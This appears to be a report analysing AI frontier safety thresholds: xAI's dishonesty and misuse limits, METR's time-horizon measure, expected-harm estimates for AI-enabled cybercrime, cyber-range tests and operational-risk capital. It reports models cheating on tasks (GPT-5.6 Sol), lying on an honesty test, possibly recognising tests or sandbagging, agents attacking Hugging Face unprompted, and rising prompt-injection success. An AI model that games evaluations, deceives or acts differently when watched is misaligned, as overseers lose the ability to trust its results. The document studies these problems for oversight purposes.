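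The limits did have one advantage, which was that anyone could check them by comparing a published score with 50 per cent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and no outsider can prove that a company has exceeded an "acceptable" risk.

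### Scores above the limit

xAI has published these dishonesty rates:

| Model | Date of report | Dishonesty rate | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with step-by-step reasoning, 63% without | Original |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original |
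| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% | Obvious role-play not counted |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | 1.90% | Obvious role-play not counted |

xAI first breached the limit six days after publishing the framework. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that the score raised no serious concerns because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. The card did not mention the limit. The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the limit made no exception for a model's purpose, and questioned why loss of control would not apply to coding agents. An exception for specialised models might be reasonable, but xAI made this one after seeing the result, so the limit was not binding in the sense used for the third stage of adoption.

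Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a short instruction to be truthful cut the rate from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning, and from 63 to 54 per cent without. xAI's framework had listed this kind of instruction among its safeguards a month earlier, but xAI left it out of the version it deployed and recommended that developers add one for sensitive uses.

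Grok 4.1's 49 per cent was technically a pass. With 1,000 questions, however, the standard error is

√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) = 1.6 percentage points

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 52 per cent. On a new set of similar questions the same model could easily have failed. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one half, xAI would need a score of about 47 per cent or less, but its limit left no margin for sampling error.

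The rates then fell steeply, but xAI changed the test at the same time. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* explains that the new grading does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is defensible, since an actor speaking lines is not lying, but someone has to judge which role-play is obvious. xAI gave no score under the old grading, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour. JPMorgan's change of VaR model in 2012 raised the same problem. xAI could solve it by publishing scores for a few models under both grading methods. It now treats the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

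The limit on restricted queries is harder to check, because xAI did not at first publish the answer rate for them. It reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand requests, in six languages, for help with serious crimes. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI disclosed that its earlier tests had mistakenly used only the English requests. When tested in all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7 per cent of the requests with reasoning and 5 per cent without.

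The same document contains the first results for restricted knowledge. xAI's filter, which screens users' questions before the model answers, missed 3 per cent of the biology queries and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20 per cent of the biology queries and 12 per cent of the chemistry ones. The framework does not specify whether the limit applies to such attacks. The model may also refuse some queries that the filter misses, so these figures do not show whether xAI met its limit.

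Some measures without a limit got worse. On AgentHarm, a test of whether a model will carry out malicious tasks using software tools, the failure rate rose from 14 per cent for Grok 4 to 30 per cent for Grok 4.20. The success rate of attacks that hijack the model through planted instructions rose from 2 to 33 per cent. xAI nonetheless judged in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that the model, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones.

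### How many tests a 5 per cent limit needs

A tester can never observe a model's true failure rate, only the failures in a sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 5 per cent, 58 trials produce no failures 5.1 per cent of the time and 59 trials do so 4.8 per cent of the time. A tester therefore needs 59 trials without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent. Each failure raises the number, and so does a stricter limit:

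| Limit | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 5 per cent limit requires 93 trials with one failure and 124 with two. xAI did not publish how many restricted queries it used to measure its 3 per cent miss rate. If there were 100, with three misses, a filter with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would do at least as well about 26 per cent of the time. If there were 400, with twelve misses, that chance would be below 4 per cent, and xAI could be fairly confident that the true rate was under 5 per cent.

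The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester runs 60 trials by writing ten queries and translating each into six languages. If a model that refuses a query in one language nearly always refuses it in the others, the evidence is closer to that from ten trials. Ten clean results only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

A limit on the failure rate also assumes that real misuse resembles a random draw from the test queries, but a deliberate attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting a harmful answer within 14 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 59. Attackers can also reuse and share a wording that works, and the failure rate for anyone who knows it may be close to 100 per cent. A limit on the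 failure rate is a reasonable check on how a filter handles ordinary traffic. For determined attackers, a better measure is how much time and skill they need to get the first harmful answer.

### The framework without the numbers

In December 2025 xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the August document to comply with California's new law, and kept both limits word for word. xAI's edition of 30 June 2026 dropped them. It uses the vocabulary of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and allows release only if xAI finds the risks "acceptable", with a safety margin of unstated size. The final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence, much as at Anthropic and OpenAI.

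xAI may still have numerical limits internally. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the company reports that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the framework's "safety thresholds", but the public June text gives no values for them. Readers can see the scores and have to take xAI's word that they are low enough.

With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused about 98 per cent of dangerous biology queries and 97 per cent of chemistry ones, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. If these queries resemble the restricted set, both models would have met the old limit, so xAI does not seem to have made the change to avoid a breach. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, also found that Grok 4.6 could tell harmful aims from protective ones in disguised requests. The model would help to neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one. Nearly all of these refusals came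 from the model's own reasoning rather than from separate filters, so they could fail if an attacker misled the model about the purpose of a request.

Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance makes any later weakening of standards visible. xAI's numbers were poorly chosen, but a critic used them to identify a breach within weeks. Under the June 2026 text, he could only say that he disagreed with xAI's judgement.

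### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's measure starts with people. Skilled programmers complete a set of software tasks while METR times them. There are more than 100 tasks, which take a person between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

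chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b is how sharply success drops as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. The model then completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

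The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that cut recent models' figures by up to 20 per cent. The last two are later METR estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
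| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The trend in time horizons is much clearer than any single estimate. On an earlier version of the tasks, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper bound is almost five times the lower. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours. Aigazine gives the 95 per cent interval for that estimate as 6 to nearly 98 hours, with an upper bound about sixteen times the lower.

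The intervals widen because the set has few very long tasks. Suppose it has six tasks of about 16 hours and a model completes three of them. If those six alone determined the curve, with b at 1, the horizon would be 16 hours. The estimate would be 32 hours if the model completed four tasks and 8 hours if it completed two. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because timing one person on a 100-hour task takes two and a half weeks of skilled work.

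### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software setup. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World gives the three estimates that METR got by counting these attempts in different ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
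|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is almost six years of work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a capable model.

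If a company had a limit of 24 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. A company that uses the horizon as a limit therefore has to decide how to count cheating before it sees the results, because choosing the rule afterwards would mean choosing the outcome. It should probably also report the cheating rate separately. A model that breaks rules to get a good score is a concern whatever its horizon, as the attack on Hugging Face showed a few weeks later.

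### What the horizon has been used to decide

METR itself provides the clearest case of a safety verdict that cites the time horizon. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to two dangers: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and escape control. Its reasons included that the model's horizon fit the existing trend and that its design and training had not changed in risky ways. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before METR could publish this verdict or its later report on Sol, which makes the check weaker than one by a reviewer who can publish freely.

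None of the thresholds described so far at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI uses a time horizon. Anthropic's threshold for AI research uses the trend in a different test score. The time horizon has therefore reached the second stage of adoption, where decision-makers take a measure into account but are not bound by it.

There are good reasons not to turn METR's time horizon into a limit on risk. It measures ability at software tasks, and a model that can do a day's programming might build a shop's website or malware. Like any capability score, it is only one input to an estimate of risk, and it is little guide to a model's ability at laboratory work. Its 50 per cent success rate also suits some dangers better than others. A hacker who can try the same attack a hundred times needs far less reliability than that, while a company that wants to replace its researchers needs much more. Tests in which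 a model attacks a simulated computer network are closer to an actual harm.

The horizon is more useful as a warning. A model with a 30-minute horizon is unlikely to carry out a month-long research project alone, so a company can reasonably spend less on testing for that danger. This argument weakens as the horizon grows and fails when METR can give only a lower bound.

### When a model recognises a test

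Both kinds of score rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. A model could lie less on MASK because the questions look like an honesty test. It could also lower its time horizon by deliberately doing badly on long programming tasks, which researchers call sandbagging.

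xAI has published a partial measure of the problem. For Grok 4.20, an automated tool created detailed scenarios that put the model under pressure to misbehave, and the model stated in 9 per cent of them that it might be in a test. The figure was 10 per cent for Grok 4 and 8 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI cautioned that it does not rule out awareness that the model leaves unstated.

If Grok 4.20 never lies when it recognises a test, and it recognised 9 per cent of the MASK questions as tests, then its true dishonesty rate is only slightly higher than the measured 27 per cent, at about 30 per cent (27 ÷ 0.91). For the true rate to reach xAI's old limit of 50 per cent, the model would have had to recognise 46 per cent of the questions. It would then have recognised about four questions without saying so for every one where it did say so. The published evidence does not rule this out.

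For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited written reasoning. This helps testers detect cheating and test awareness, but only if the model writes those thoughts down. xAI is trying to make its scenarios more realistic and also watches how Grok behaves in public on the social network X. Observing ordinary use avoids the problem of the model recognizing a test, but it cannot replace MASK, because testers can count a false statement as a lie only after asking the model separately what it believes.

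## Estimating the expected harm of a model release

An estimate of a model's expected harm combines how many people would misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do, and is expressed in dollars or deaths per year. In December 2025, researchers outside the big AI companies published some of the first detailed estimates of this kind, for cybercrime. In July 2026, another group estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime losses. Most of the inputs to that figure are the group's own guesses, and the group could not produce a figure for biological weapons.

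### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

The 2025 estimates use a method from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
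4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given test result.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the yearly harm.

For crimes that people commit with AI, there are four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack five companies a year, succeed 10 per cent of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of groups, the attacks per group and the success rate by 20 per cent each, and the damage per success by 10 per cent, the expected harm rises by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about 1.9, to about $190 million a year. The model adds about $90 million a year in expected harm, although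 no factor rises by more than 20 per cent.

In each round of the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round keeps a pessimist's answers together. Mixing answers from different experts would make high and low ones partly cancel out, and the range of results would look too narrow.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether an outside reviewer would notice errors in the no-AI estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors.

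### What the experts estimated for cyber crime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measured AI ability with two public tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

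The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, in which a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. A typical question was how likely the group would be to succeed at a certain step if a given puzzle were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve.

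For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and estimated everything again. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about the first three also grew with the difficulty of the puzzle. Some answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently without taking that estimate into account, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

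Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less certain and give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues measured this by correlating the width of an expert's ranges with the distance of their estimates from the average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so the width of some experts' ranges was almost unrelated to that distance.

In the combined result, the average harm was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values because a few very high values pulled it up. If eight experts put the added harm at $10 million and a ninth puts it at $1 billion, the average is $120 million, a figure none of them gave. Expected harm has to include extreme possibilities, but here it also depends heavily on which experts agreed to take part.

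For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

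With the best models of October 2025, the estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. It was lower for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but part of the fall comes from the way the simulation calculates averages:

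average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the no-AI estimate of the damage from an attack has a best guess of $1 million and a range from zero to $14 million, which gives an expected damage of $3 million. A simulated expert then raises the best guess to $1.2 million to account for AI, but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The expected damage is now $1.2 million, a fall of 60 per cent, even though the best guess rose. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates, so these two results are weak evidence that AI reduces any kind of cyber crime.

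The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates for current AI were also soon out of date, because they had based them on a model that solved 55 per cent of Cybench, and by July 2026 the best score was about 93 per cent.

### The added harm from public access

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026) use the same approach to look for a minimum threshold that all AI companies could share. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and lower or higher for other kinds of release.

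The calculation starts from an estimate that cyber crime would cause $500 billion in losses a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced this estimate by combining surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures on security spending. Reported losses are much smaller, but many victims never report a crime. The FBI received complaints covering $16.6 billion in losses in 2024.

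Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how many extra attempts a model like Mythos Preview would cause.

| Type of attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
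| Business e-mail fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four types by the most skilled attackers | | | | | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | $67.9 billion |

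For ransomware against large companies, 10 per cent of 50,000 is 5,000 extra attempts. If 60 per cent succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion.

Only the $500 billion total rests on a published estimate of losses. The authors chose the attempts, success rates and damage for each type so that the ten would add up to that total. The numbers of extra attempts are their guesses as well, and so are all the AI success rates except the 60 per cent, which they took from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six runs out of ten. They also worked out a success rate for such attacks from the separate steps, using the values for the 2025 ransomware scenario:

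0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

This figure is about a seventh of the 60 per cent in the table, and the paper does not resolve the discrepancy. With the lower figure, the added harm from the two attacks on large companies would be $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

Other simplifications raise or lower the total. The calculation applies the AI success rates only to extra attempts, as if existing criminals did not use the model. If they did, and succeeded as often as the newcomers in the first six types of attack, the added harm would be about $164 billion. The calculation also ignores the help that AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from the first four types, the total would be $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of that harm, the total would be $18.25 billion.

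### How far access would have to fall

Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. To stay below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what they would have with public access. The target is 7.4 per cent if cyber crime without AI costs $100 billion a year, and 0.7 per cent if it costs $1 trillion.

| Kind of release | Exposure factor | Added harm, central estimate | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion |
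|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download and modify | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion or $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the company | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion or $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion or $0.63 billion |
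| Company staff only | about 0 | below $0.01 billion | below $0.01 billion |

The exposure factors are also guesses, and whether a release to vetted customers is acceptable depends on them. If the true factors for vetted customers are all a little more than three times the guesses, the expected harm from this kind of release also exceeds $1 billion. The conclusion about public access is more robust because it holds across the whole range for the baseline.

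To replace a guess with evidence, a company would have to measure several things separately:

exposure = access × ability retained × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Suppose 10 per cent of attackers get through a company's identity checks. Filters leave them with half of the model's useful abilities, usage limits halve their speed, and the company fails to detect half of them. Multiplying these figures gives 1.25 per cent of public exposure. If attackers can get another 0.5 per cent through stolen accounts or a stolen copy of the model, the total is 1.75 per cent, which is above the 1.5 per cent target.

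The $1 billion benchmark is a poor fit for this estimate. It comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which counts more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic, whereas the estimate adds up a year of crimes around the world, most of them small. A model would fail if it raised cyber crime by 0.2 per cent of the $500 billion baseline, a change nobody could detect in a total that might be $100 billion or $1 trillion. The paper uses the benchmark only to indicate an order of magnitude.

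### Cyber-range results and a trigger that needs one success

The lowest trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar estimate. It uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several models on one such range, where a complete attack on a company's network takes 32 steps. The paper collects these results:

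| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 count comes from OpenAI's own system card. For Mythos Preview, AISI first reported three complete attacks out of ten in April 2026, and the count of six comes from a later evaluation. If the true success rate was 45 per cent both times, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the later result does not show that the success rate had changed.

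The row for Mythos Preview also appears to mix the two evaluations. An average of 22 steps over ten runs makes 220 steps in total. Six complete attacks would account for 192 of these, leaving only seven steps for each of the four failed runs, although the older Opus 4.6 averaged 16. With three complete attacks, the seven failed runs would average about 18 steps, which is much more plausible, so the average probably comes from the April evaluation. Either number of complete attacks is enough to set off the proposed trigger.

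A model sets it off if the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate is above zero. This is a confidence interval calculated from exact probabilities, which makes it suitable for small samples. For one success in ten runs, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the rate p at which at least one success would have a 2.5 per cent chance:

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 0.25 per cent

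However many runs there are, the lower end is above zero if at least one succeeds and exactly zero otherwise, so the statistical rule is the same as "at least one success". Anterola and colleagues adopted it to prevent a single noisy result from deciding the matter, but under this rule a single success is still enough to decide it.

In one sense the rule doesn't need to guard against chance. A model that cannot complete the attack will never complete it by luck, so one real success proves that it can. A false alarm would require a different kind of error, such as a fault in the scoring or a model that had seen the solution in training. The more serious problem is that a capable model can escape the trigger by chance, especially if the developer does few runs:

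| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would pass a test of ten runs more often than not. Fixing the number of runs in advance, as the paper requires, stops a company from ending the test early, but ten runs are still too few. If a company instead had to show that the upper end of the interval was below some value, it would have a reason to do more runs.

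A stricter trigger has the opposite drawback. If the lower end of the interval had to be above 5 per cent, a model would need three successes in ten. Mythos Preview would meet that trigger on either count, but GPT-5.5 would not. When a rule only leads to extra safeguards, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger, so "at least one success" is defensible if there are enough runs.

The result also depends on how much computing the tester allows. The official budget is 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run. Performance on the range rose by up to 59 per cent when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who uses more.

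The dollar estimate also doesn't support putting the trigger at the first complete attack. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, because phishing, fraud and simple malware don't require that ability. GPT-5.5's two successes raise the total to $55.9 billion. By the $1 billion benchmark, models needed extra safeguards long before any could complete the range.

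### Thresholds worded as harm or as ability

Google DeepMind already defines its cyber threshold in terms of harm. As Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model crosses the threshold if it helps with major cyber attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Meta's 2025 policy also started from outcomes, with its highest level covering models that would uniquely enable a scenario leading to catastrophe. OpenAI's thresholds instead describe what a model can do.

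A threshold based on harm can account for safeguards and the number of likely attackers, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale". "Uniquely" is also a demanding condition, because a model that makes an attack much easier might not meet it if a skilled team could carry out the attack without AI. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if very few attackers could get access to it.

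In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the cyber range, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at the time and its policy did not require any particular response, so the delay to Mythos that Amodei cites was voluntary.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend combining the two kinds of threshold. A company should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use estimates of harm to help choose its capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions. Suppose a company accepts $1 billion of added harm a year and experts estimate the following:

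| Hardest task the model can solve | Estimated added harm |
|---|---|
| Task A | $0.2 billion |
| Task B | $0.7 billion |
| Task C | $1.6 billion |

The company could require stronger safeguards for any model that solves task C, or task B if it wants a margin for error. Testers would then check whether each new model solves the task, and the company would not have to estimate global cybercrime losses in the week before a release. When better data become available, the company can move the threshold and explain why.

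This advice is sensible while the estimates are so uncertain, because an error in one estimate does not directly decide whether a model is released. But it also lets a company set the capability threshold first and then find a harm estimate to justify it. Publishing the acceptable level of harm in advance would make this harder.

### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues measure the harm from biological weapons in casualties. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, but they do not estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of deaths. There are almost no past attacks from which to estimate these factors, so experts have to judge how well a hypothetical group would do. Estimates for cyber crime, by contrast, can be checked against data on later attacks.

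Existing experiments cover only parts of the problem. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with the AI models of the time and plans made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's trials, people's scores on written laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise.

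AI helps most with the stages that depend on information, while producing and delivering a weapon also require materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues argue that help with planning may therefore make little difference to the overall chance of success. If planning succeeds 50 per cent of the time, production succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the other stages always work, the overall chance is 0.5 per cent. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this to 1 per cent, whereas one that increased production's success rate to 10 per cent would raise it to 5 per cent.

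The argument is right about where the largest increases could come from, but a small increase can still matter. If a successful attack would kill a million people, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 1 per cent adds 5,000 expected deaths per attempt. The practical barriers may also be lower than they look. A group with two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, has a 19 per cent chance of completing it. The paper adds that laboratory automation and AI tools for designing proteins are already weakening some of these barriers.

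They therefore describe only what a future trigger might look like. To set one, experts would have to estimate AI's effect on each stage, especially the practical ones, and a simulation would have to combine their estimates. Until someone does this work, companies have to base biological thresholds on partial tests and expert opinion.

### Missing scenarios and false precision

Lists of attackers, targets and methods like those in the 2025 study allow about 560 combinations, of which the researchers modelled nine. They favoured common crimes because data exist for them. Their experts pointed out that AI could lead to unprecedented attacks, such as an AI agent using a self-spreading program against driverless cars. Murray and colleagues argue that such cases are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

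All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker, so they do not cover incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. More accurate estimates for the nine scenarios would still have left that incident out of the total. Because the method does not estimate all cyber risk, a low result for the nine scenarios cannot show that a model is safe to release.

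The scenarios also leave out some connections between the factors. If AI makes a crime more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt it, but the simulation draws the two factors separately. The simulation describes uncertainty about average harm, so it can understate the risk when rare events cause most of the damage.

The other common objection is that a dollar figure looks more precise than it is, whereas words like "low" and "severe" are obviously vague. Changing one assumption can move an estimate of $67.9 billion to $18 billion or $164 billion. People who repeat the figure may leave out the caveats, and a company could choose assumptions that produce a convenient answer.

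Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Anterola and colleagues' paper supports this. Its readers can see that two calculations of the same success rate differ sevenfold, and they can replace either one and work out the effect. They could not do the same with a statement that a model provides "significant" help. This is a good reason to publish the assumptions along with the result, although doing so does not make an estimate accurate enough for a legal limit.

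Explicit guesses improve only if someone checks them against what happens. The ransomware model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. The model is probably wrong if attacks don't rise, but the cause of a rise would be harder to establish because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time. Checking the exposure factors would require data on how often attackers get past identity checks, filters and monitoring, much of which may not be public.

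## Capital and insurance for rare losses

Estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model, but a regulator might still use them to set capital requirements, or an insurer to set premiums. Banks tried a similar approach for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, mistakes, failed systems and outside events. International rules from 2004 let them use their own models to calculate the capital needed for such losses, but the Basel Committee withdrew that permission in 2017. AI developers face no comparable capital requirement, and none is publicly known to hold capital calculated from a risk measure. Insurers are removing AI losses from ordinary business policies, and the separate AI cover they sell is tiny compared with the harms described in developers' safety policies.

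### The advanced measurement approach

The Basel II accord of 2004 introduced a separate capital requirement for operational risk and offered three ways to calculate it. The simplest set the requirement at a fixed percentage of a bank's gross income. The most complex was the advanced measurement approach. It let a bank combine its own loss records with other banks' losses and its staff's judgement, according to *Functional Correlation Approach to Operational Risk in Banking Organizations*, which describes the Basel Committee's proposals. American regulators made the advanced approach compulsory for the largest banks.

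Under the most common version, a bank sorted its past losses into a grid. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) describes one with eight business lines and seven types of event, so that a bank might treat fraud in retail banking separately from system failures in trading. The bank then took three steps:

1. Estimate how many losses happen in a year (the frequency).
2. Estimate how likely a loss is to exceed any given size (the severity).
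3. Simulate a very large number of years. For each year, a computer draws a number of losses, draws a size for each and adds them up.

The capital requirement was the total annual loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. For their own planning, banks typically used a stricter level of about one year in 3,300, according to *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014). The requirement is a quantile, like VaR for trading losses, but it covers a whole year and a much rarer event.

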